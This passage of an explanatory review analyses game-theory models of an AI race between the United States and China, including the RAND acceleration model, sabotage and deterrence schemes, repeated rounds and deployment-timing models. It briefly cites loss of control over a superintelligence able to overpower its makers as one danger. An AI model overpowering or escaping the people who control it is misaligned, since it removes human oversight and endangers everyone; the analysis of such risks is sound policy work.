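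Changing g has the same effect as changing the danger, though people who argue over this threshold mostly argue about the danger. Suppose the technology spreads so quickly that coming second is worth 8 instead of 2. Then g falls to 0.5, and even the less dangerous race, with c = 1, becomes a coordination game. The same happens if cutting corners adds so little speed that the careful country still comes first 40 per cent of the time, which makes g equal to 0.8. Abraham and colleagues mention that this could happen if minor accidents cause a public backlash that slows the faster country down. They also mention that coming second could be better than coming first, which would make g negative and the race a Harmony game.

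The ratio g/c also determines how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Compared with accelerating, holding back gains a country c − g if the rival also holds back and loses it g if the rival accelerates, so it should hold back when the probability that the rival will do the same is above g/c. With c = 2.1, this threshold is 95 per cent. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but few governments would be that sure of a rival. With c above 4, the threshold falls below 50 per cent, so a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to accelerate than not.

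### When the danger adds up

Abraham and colleagues do not work out how their result changes if the second country to accelerate adds danger too. The simplest version makes the risks add up, so that each country loses c if one accelerates and 2c if both do. With c = 3, mutual acceleration then gives each country 6 − 6 = 0:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
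| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival accelerates, Country 1 now gets 1 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. If its rival stays on the baseline path, it gets 6 by holding back and 5 by accelerating. Holding back is best whatever the rival does, so this is a Harmony game. Accelerating now brings a loss of c whatever the rival does, so the net gain is always g − c. When c is below the threshold of 2, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above it, neither country has to trust the other, because each would hold back even if it were certain the other would accelerate.

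Intermediate cases are possible too. Suppose the second country to accelerate adds k times as much danger as the first. Accelerating against an accelerating rival then pays only if g is greater than kc, which gives these ranges when g = 2:

| Danger added by the second country | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (k = 0, the RAND model) | c below 2 | c above 2 | never |
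| half as much as the first (k = 0.5) | c below 2 | c from 2 to 4 | c above 4 |
| as much as the first (k = 1) | c below 2 | never | c above 2 |

If the second country to race adds more danger than the first, the race can also become Chicken. With k = 1.5, this happens when c is between 1.33 and 2. A race could behave this way if two hurried programmes made war likely but one alone did not.

The right value of k depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, a second careless project adds little risk. If the danger is that criminals will steal a poorly guarded model and use it to make a weapon, each careless country is a separate source of risk. Two independent 10 per cent chances combine to 19 per cent, so the second adds 9 percentage points to the first 10, and k is about 0.9. RAND's cost c covers both dangers, but a single k can't be right for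 both. A government that mainly fears theft is therefore closer to a Harmony game than the original RAND table suggests.

### A race that neither side has to run

Restraint in the RAND model still means building AGI, only more carefully. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives both sides the option of not building superintelligence at all. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, there is a probability q that it loses control and both sides get −D. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other side gets −W. If both build, each is equally likely to win, the possible W and −W cancel out, and only the expected disaster remains. The payoffs are:

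| | Other side doesn't build | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't build** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if building alone is worth less than 0, which means that qD is greater than (1 − q)W. Rearranged, that is

q > W/(W + D).

The threshold probability of disaster is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Unless disaster is certain, building remains the best reply to a rival that builds, so the race is a coordination game above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

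This is the RAND condition with the expected prize (1 − q)W in place of g and the expected disaster qD in place of c. The trust a country needs is therefore (1 − q)W/qD. With D = 9W and q = 20 per cent, a country should hold back if it is more than 44 per cent sure that the other will. If q is 12 per cent, it has to be more than 81 per cent sure. A treaty is possible just above the threshold, as the post claims, but it would be fragile.

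Commenters on the post questioned the size of W. One said that a winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe to pursue its own values, which might make W larger than D. If W were four times D, the threshold would be 80 per cent. The commenter doubted that real leaders reason like this, but suggested that a leader might want fast progress towards superintelligence in order to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, although laboratory chief executives might be. The commenter expected leaders to start taking life extension seriously at about the same time as extinction.

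A benefit of that kind can also change the game in a second way, because it might arrive whoever wins. Suppose it adds W to the payoffs of both winner and loser, which makes them 2W and 0, while D is still 9W. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium only if q is above 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 10 per cent it is Deadlock, because both sides prefer a race to a world in which nobody builds. According to the post, Deadlock appears at low risks whenever the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing.

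Another commenter proposed a game in which any strike destroys everyone, so restraint is the safe choice. The author replied that something similar happens if a loser's AI can also cause disaster. With two independent chances of disaster and D = 9W, restraint becomes the best reply to a builder once q is above W/D, about 11 per cent. The game is then a coordination game only when q is between 10 and 11 per cent, and Harmony when q is higher. The additive version of the RAND race gives nearly the same result.

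### The case that racing is dominant

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his argument that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He argues that an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding to break out of. In the post's terms, he thinks W is so large that building alone is better than mutual restraint.

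The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. But a country that holds back from building AGI, Ash argues, has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

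The 50 per cent figure is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a country that builds while its rival holds back doesn't lose the race. It does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With D = 9W and q = 20 per cent, it would have to be about 71 per cent sure if losing meant a loss of 5W, compared with 44 per cent if losing meant a loss of W. Ash's argument is therefore a good reason to expect an agreement to be hard to reach, but it doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

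The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument that accepts a high risk. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology could destroy them but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. It argues that ignoring the danger is rational because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But sharing a risk doesn't make it smaller for the country that creates it. At a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, building against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of the catastrophe. The argument is much stronger if the rival is certain to build anyway, but it then describes the bad equilibrium of a coordination game.

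Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a more careful case that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that acceleration is "plausibly dominant". If competitors hold back, the first to reach advanced AI may capture the whole market, helped by its hold on data, talent and users. If competitors accelerate, anyone who holds back becomes obsolete. He also argues that everyone would be better off if all held back, partly because hurried development could leave even the winner with a net loss.

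Those two arguments conflict. If winning is worth less than nothing, a country whose rival holds back has no reason to race, so acceleration is not dominant. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is large enough that both sides prefer mutual restraint but small enough that each would still gain by racing alone. In the post's model with D = 9W, the chance of disaster must therefore be between 0 and 10 per cent. Dasdan's other reasons for preferring restraint include the possibility that leads are temporary, which would also make acceleration less attractive by reducing the prize.

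His fallback argument is more consistent. If leaders ignore or discount extinction, they may still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for talent, and they could be caught in a lower-stakes prisoner's dilemma. He acknowledges that he hasn't established the payoff conditions for AI in general, and that wasteful spending alone doesn't show that all participants would prefer restraint.

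### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want to race and argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. Advocates of an American ASI project assume that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman find three dangers in those assumptions:

- **War.** A rival facing the loss of its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. The leading country escapes this danger only if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, if it can keep an enormous project secret, or if its rival expects to win. In the last case the race is close and the leader can't count on victory either.
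- **Loss of control.** A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its makers. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow very fast, which is when keeping control is hardest.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and could use it to end democracy there.

All three lower the payoff from racing alone, which Aschenbrenner thinks is so high. The argument can be put in RAND's terms if the danger is proportional to the prize, so that c = r(A − B). The race is then a coordination game if r is greater than 0.5 − x, whatever the size of the prize. With x = 0.25, a danger worth more than a quarter of the prize is enough. Someone who thinks ASI will change less has both a smaller danger to worry about and a smaller prize to race for.

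The first two dangers seem to support this conclusion better than the third, the end of democracy. That would be a loss for a democratic state and most of its citizens, but the leader or company that would control the system could gain from it.

Their paper is less clear about how much trust the dilemma requires. Their payoff table gives each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, with 2 and 0 when only one cooperates. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, the table is a Harmony game, because a country that cooperates alone gets 2 and so does better by cooperating whatever its rival does. The table is a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. In that case, a country should cooperate if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will. But in their earlier example, where the United States sees a 10 per cent danger in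 building, it should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power, so their conclusion that verification could be "far from perfect" depends on how large those dangers are.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, claim that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, which could describe either a coordination game or a Harmony game. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification matters much more in a coordination game than in a Harmony game, where each state would hold back without knowing what the other was doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if someone responds to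 cheating.

### Unequal countries

The models so far treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. Each country either races or pauses. Pausing slows a country down but avoids the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe that follows if a racing country wins. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C. The greater the technological uncertainty, the more the result depends on luck and the less on capability and speed.

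Suppose the countries are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and expects 0.5. A country that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is worth less than 0.5 once C is above 1.6, so mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium there. If the rival is racing, pausing becomes the better reply only when C is above 8.9. The formulas in their appendix give these thresholds for equal countries:

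| Conditions | Both race | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, uncertainty doubled | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three regions Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Safe Harmony is possible here, unlike in the RAND model, because only the winner's choice creates danger. A country that holds back while its rival races still has some chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe.

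The fourth region, Subversion, exists only when one country is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even though the laggard races. Both race when C is lower, and both pause when it is higher.

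Modelling a gap between countries also helps to resolve a disagreement about close races. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that the closer a race is, the more sense it makes to call a truce. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to cut corners is greatest when countries are level. Their formulas partly support both claims. Parity makes an agreement to pause easier to keep, because mutual pausing is an equilibrium between equals once C is above 1.6, whereas with the 88 per cent leader C has to be above 3.6. But parity also makes it harder to stop racing without an agreement, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium between equals until C reaches 8.9.

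Roussel and colleagues describe the pause as a moratorium, but when both countries pause in their model, one still goes on to win, with no risk of catastrophe. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a perfectly safe one, not with a permanent ban. The thresholds would change if a pause removed only part of the danger, or if one side wanted no superintelligence at all.

An agreement can also give the two countries different payoffs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. In the high-cost race, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country because each still has an even chance of coming first. If the deal guaranteed that one country would come second, that country would get only 2 from restraint. It would do better without the deal, getting 5 by accelerating alone or 3 in an open race. Salib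 recommends that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress, which would reduce the payoff China expects from refusing.

### Evidence on the disputed payoffs

Most of the disagreement is over the value of racing against a rival that holds back. That value depends on how long a lead lasts, how much speed a country gains by taking less care over safety, how likely disaster is and how leaders value the results.

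Evidence on the first of these is mixed. The Austrian research institute oiip considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, computing power and talent are so concentrated. Dasdan points out that releases by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 suggested that capabilities can spread and leads can be short. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up and nobody gets a decisive advantage. How quickly followers catch up today doesn't show what would happen after a sudden jump in capability, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

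Surveys of researchers provide estimates of the likelihood of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent figure partly on one with more than 2,700 respondents, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. They also report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the post's model is a coordination game if disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At 5 per cent, disaster has to be more than 19 times as bad. No survey of researchers can establish that ratio for a government, and people who agree on the likelihood of disaster can still disagree about which game the race is.

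Leaders' beliefs matter most for predicting their actions. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. The United States has also reversed some of this. Lawfare recounts that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements and published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from KU Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold.

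Concern had grown again by September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin wrote that incidents and warnings had made the danger of self-improving AI a central public issue, but thought the industry's competing incentives could still prevent a slowdown. Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down.

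Continued racing doesn't show which game the countries are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game. Dasdan's main example of competitive pressure has a similar weakness. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million, despite years of international talks on weapons. But as he acknowledges, countries already at war may not both want a limit on drones. Better evidence would be a case in which one government was confident that the other had stopped. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) says restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If c is below g, restraint isn't rational even with complete confidence.

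## Moves and timing: what players can do, in what order and how often

In the two-country race, each government decides only how fast to go. It can't steal its rival's work, attack its rival's data centres or prepare to come second. Leaving an option out of a model amounts to assuming it would make no difference, but adding an option can remove an equilibrium.

### Sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the countries play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

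Sabotage can also undo restraint in the high-cost race, where mutual restraint was an equilibrium. Suppose a country on the baseline path can sabotage its rival at a cost to itself of 0.5. Sabotage slows the rival by as much as cutting corners would speed it up. A country that sabotages a rival on the baseline path therefore comes first 75 per cent of the time, and one that sabotages an accelerating rival has an even chance. Country 1's payoffs are:

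| Country 1's choice | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated | Country 2: baseline and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| **Accelerated** | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Baseline and sabotage** | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because a country can get 7.5 by sabotaging a rival that holds back. The two equilibria without random choices are now mutual sabotage, which gives each country 5.5, and mutual acceleration, which gives each 3. This happens even though the countries are no more hostile and AGI is no more dangerous than before. A country gains from sabotage because the better odds add 2 to its payoff, which is more than sabotage subtracts. If likely retaliation made sabotage subtract more than 2, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium again.

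Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

### Sabotage as a threat

Sabotage could also support restraint if countries used it only against a rival that accelerates. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort preventively, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

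In the low-cost race, Country 2's threat of sabotage is credible only if sabotage would leave it better off than doing nothing. Suppose Country 2 discovers that Country 1 is accelerating, but too late to catch up by accelerating too. If Country 2 does nothing, it gets 3 and Country 1 gets 7. If it sabotages Country 1's programme, both return to the baseline path with equal chances, which is worth 6 to each, minus what each loses in the conflict. If each loses 2, Country 2 prefers sabotage, which gives it 4 instead of 3. Country 1 can foresee this and holds back, because it would get only 4 by accelerating.

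If the conflict costs 4, perhaps because it could become a nuclear war, Country 2 would get only 2 from sabotage and would rather accept defeat. Its threat is then not credible, so Country 1 accelerates. The threat also fails when the conflict costs 2 but sabotage works only half the time, because Country 2 then expects 2.5. Deterrence is easier when Country 2 has more to fear from its rival's programme. In the high-cost race, Country 2 gets only 1 if it does nothing, so it would carry out reliable sabotage at any conflict cost below 5.

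IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists some reasons why doing nothing might look so bad. A small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, and the leader could then interfere with its rivals' programmes. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, China would be no better off than under American dominance. China would therefore have a reason to act whether or not it thought the Americans could control their system.

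Critics mostly doubt that states would carry out the threat or that sabotage would work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

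If they are right, the threat of sabotage is weakest early on, when carrying it out would be least dangerous, and strongest when little time is left. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so a state could attack a rival that had not crossed the line. The risk of a mistaken attack gives a country less reason to hold back, because restraint no longer guarantees its safety.

Resilience is another option missing from the original table. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes it, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, including by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND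 model, such preparations would raise B, the value of coming second. If both countries raised B far enough, even the low-cost race would become a coordination game, and neither country would have to threaten the other. The race would also become a coordination game if the technology spread quickly.

### What players do when they can do anything

A modeller can look for moves missing from a model by watching people play with few restrictions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that they ran between 2020 and 2024. In its standard form, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Teams commit to their choices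 without seeing each other's, and can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies told governments that safety was a priority but often neglected it internally. Agreements to slow down usually needed a government to nationalise a company or form a partnership with it, and deception remained common afterwards. Races often split the teams into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner deploying its system.

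Several of these moves would change the RAND model. Theft helps the slower country catch up, which reduces the gain from accelerating. Military action before deployment adds a move after the RAND game ends. Teams also often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time, whereas the RAND model has exactly one winner.

The exercises are better evidence of what players might try than of how often real governments would try it. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Many of the players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and the facilitators completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

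### Who moves first

In the high-cost race, if Country 1 moves first and Country 2 sees its move, both countries show restraint, by backward induction. In the low-cost race, the order makes no difference because accelerating is a dominant strategy.

Order matters most when the countries differ. Suppose Country 1 puts the cost of acceleration at 1 and Country 2 puts it at 3. If they choose at the same time, Country 1 accelerates because that is its dominant strategy, and Country 2, expecting this, accelerates too. Country 1 gets 5 and Country 2 gets 3. If Country 1 moves first and Country 2 sees its choice, Country 2 will copy it. Country 1 then gets 6 by holding back and 5 by accelerating, so it holds back, and both countries get 6.

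The result depends on Country 1, the less worried country, going first. If Country 2 held back first, Country 1 would take advantage and accelerate. Country 1's move must also be hard to reverse, because once Country 2 has committed to the baseline path, Country 1 would get a payoff of 7 by switching to acceleration. An announcement alone is therefore not enough, and Country 1 would have to do something like dismantle the computing power it needs to accelerate.

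*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that this advantage can disappear if the second player observes the first player's move with even a small chance of error. Suppose Country 2's intelligence service misreads Country 1's choice 5 per cent of the time. If Country 2 is certain that Country 1 will hold back, it will dismiss any report of acceleration as a mistake and hold back anyway. But Country 1 can then accelerate and get 7, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Unless the countries choose randomly, the only equilibrium is mutual acceleration, just as if Country 2 had seen nothing, and this remains true even if the error rate is one in a million.

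When both countries put the cost at 3, noise is less harmful. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, because Country 1 gains nothing by accelerating against a restrained rival. But mutual acceleration also becomes an equilibrium again, because if Country 2 is certain that Country 1 will accelerate, it will dismiss a report of restraint as a mistake.

Later work made Bagwell's result less alarming. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that equilibria in which players randomize can preserve almost all the value of moving first. In one such equilibrium of the unequal race with a 5 per cent error rate, Country 1 holds back about 97 per cent of the time, and Country 2 responds to a report of acceleration by accelerating about 57 per cent of the time. Country 1's expected payoff is 5.9, close to the 6 it would get if Country 2 saw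 its choice perfectly. Giovanni Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, found that moving first can also keep its value if the first mover has private information, because the second player then can't predict the first move and has good reason to pay attention to an imperfect report.

These replies seem more relevant to an AI race than the original result. Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do, so they are unlikely to ignore their own intelligence reports. Bagwell's argument is still a reason not to assume that a visible commitment must work.

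### Repeated rounds

Governments can revise their AI policies many times before anyone builds AGI. In a second version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, each country collects an interim return from its less advanced AI and the race continues. If AGI does arrive, with probability 1 − p, the countries receive the payoffs in the original table and the game ends.

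Suppose each country chooses one path and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If its payoff from AGI is u and its interim return is v, the total value V of the race satisfies

V = (1 − p)u + p(v + V), which gives V = u + (p/(1 − p))v.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds that end without AGI. Let C be the interim return when both countries hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates while its rival holds back. Against a restrained rival, the two options are worth:

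- **Holding back:** 6 + (p/(1 − p))C
- **Accelerating:** 6 + g − c + (p/(1 − p))F

Here g is the gain from a better chance of coming first, and c is the cost of acceleration. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F.

With g = 2, c = 1 and C − F = 0.5, this requires p to be above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, a country expects two rounds without AGI. Restraint earns it an extra 0.5 in each round, for a total of 1, which equals what it would gain by accelerating. A race that is a prisoner's dilemma when played once can therefore have a restrained equilibrium if AGI is far enough away.

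This depends on restraint bringing better interim returns, which is questionable because a country that accelerates may have better products to sell in the meantime. If acceleration earns 0.5 more per round, C − F is −0.5 and repetition makes restraint harder to sustain. The low-cost race then can't have a restrained equilibrium of this kind, and even the high-cost race loses its restrained equilibrium if p is above 2/3. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more the interim profits from accelerating add up.

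In the model so far, neither country can react to the other. Abraham and colleagues also consider a *grim trigger*, a strategy of holding back until the other country accelerates and then accelerating permanently. To isolate the effect of this threat, suppose the interim returns are all zero and c is 1. A country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, both countries accelerate from then on, and the country that cheated eventually gets 5. Its expected payoff from cheating is therefore 7 − 2p. Continued restraint gives it 6, so cheating is worse only if p is above one half.

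In many repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation because a cheat faces a long punishment. Patience helps less in a race to AGI, because the cheat may win before any punishment begins. Cooperation therefore depends on the chance that AGI does not arrive before the cheating is punished. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of passing without AGI, secret acceleration is not worthwhile if the rival discovers it within six rounds. It becomes worthwhile if it can stay hidden for seven, because the chance that AGI has still not arrived is then below one half (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

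The RAND model also assumes that acceleration changes who is likely to win but not when AGI arrives. If cheating brings AGI closer, the threat is even weaker. Suppose p is 0.6 when both countries hold back but 0.4 when one cheats. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 6.2, so a country will cheat.

Restraint is harder to sustain in a race with a known last round than in an open-ended one. In the low-cost game, both countries would accelerate in the last round because neither could be punished afterwards. Since they would accelerate in that round anyway, threatening to do so cannot deter acceleration in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the high-cost game, the countries can still show restraint throughout, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round.

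An open-ended race can also unravel if AGI becomes more likely as research advances, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but don't model. If both countries can foresee a round after which p will stay below one half, both will accelerate from then on, whatever has happened before. In the low-cost race with no interim returns, that round has the same effect as a known last round, and restraint fails from the beginning. An agreement that relied on this threat would therefore depend on governments being unsure when AGI is close.

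### When to deploy

Some models replace the choice between two paths with a choice of when to act. The "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute's article comes from one of these, which Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. Two sides decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises the probability π that the system is safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I and receives V if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both sides lose D. In the winner-takes-all case, the two roles are worth:

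- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Deploying first is therefore better than coming second if V is above I/π, however large D is. Deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The suicide region lies between these two values of V, where each side would rather deploy than come second even though its expected payoff from deploying is negative.

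When the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and I is 1, the region runs from 1.25 to 6.25 if D is 20, and from 1.25 to 51.25 if D is 200. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not discourage deployment and only widens the range of cases in which deployment is a mistake. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where a side that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. There, the expected catastrophe reduces only the payoff from striking, so a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

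Fear of catastrophe can even speed up deployment if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 per cent. If D is 20, coming second has an expected value of −6, while deploying first has an expected value of −5 even if AGI is worth nothing to the government, so it would deploy.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will certainly deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. But even a small chance that the rival will also wait makes the catastrophe affect the decision again. If that chance is 10 per cent and a world without AGI is worth zero, the threshold for deployment rises from 1.25 to 1.75 when D is 20, and to 6.25 when D is 200. If each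 side were sure the other would wait, neither would deploy anywhere in the suicide region.

Tan's main remedies change the payoffs. A developer could post a large sum that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, or the winner could share the prize. With D at 20 in the example, the second side would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize, close to an equal split, to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Sharing would also depend on the winner honouring the agreement after gaining what Tan describes as total dominance.

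### When to stop

Two other recent models let players keep watching and responding to each other, and both find that this can prevent an endless race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with a January 2026 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. In the paper's model, two firms develop AI until they decide to stop for good. Only further development of the most advanced system risks disaster, and after stopping, both firms keep earning profits from what they have built.

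A firm that is alone in the race stops once the risk from continuing outweighs the extra profit. Suppose both firms are still racing when they reach the point where the risk would outweigh the profit even against an equally advanced rival. If one stops there, the other sees it and stops too. Since either firm can end the race by stopping, backward induction implies that neither goes past that point. In the one-shot coordination game, by contrast, mutual racing is always an equilibrium, because neither country can stop the other by holding back.

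The firms may still go dangerously far. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms may continue for 3.5. By the paper's formulas, competition raises the chance of disaster before they stop from about 44 to 78 per cent. The result also requires each firm to see quickly that the other has stopped. If this takes too long, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium again, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues.

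Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. The result depends on the rate at which racing would expose the firms to disaster. In an example where safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, there are three cases:

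| Disaster rate | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Firms race, and can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace is an equilibrium, but always racing is not |

The last case reverses the RAND result, in which mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however great the danger, because a player that holds back alone prevents no harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system. If the danger is great enough, this temporary safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up. Faster safety research also encourages firms to slow down, because racing ahead of it then brings less extra growth. If safety research advanced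 at 90 per cent of the firms' top speed, the thresholds in the table would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

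## Information: what rivals know about each other and about the risk

In the *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because a firm's internal systems can be ahead of its released ones. In the RAND model, which has no such delay, the two countries are equally capable, both know the cost of acceleration, and each knows that the other knows it.

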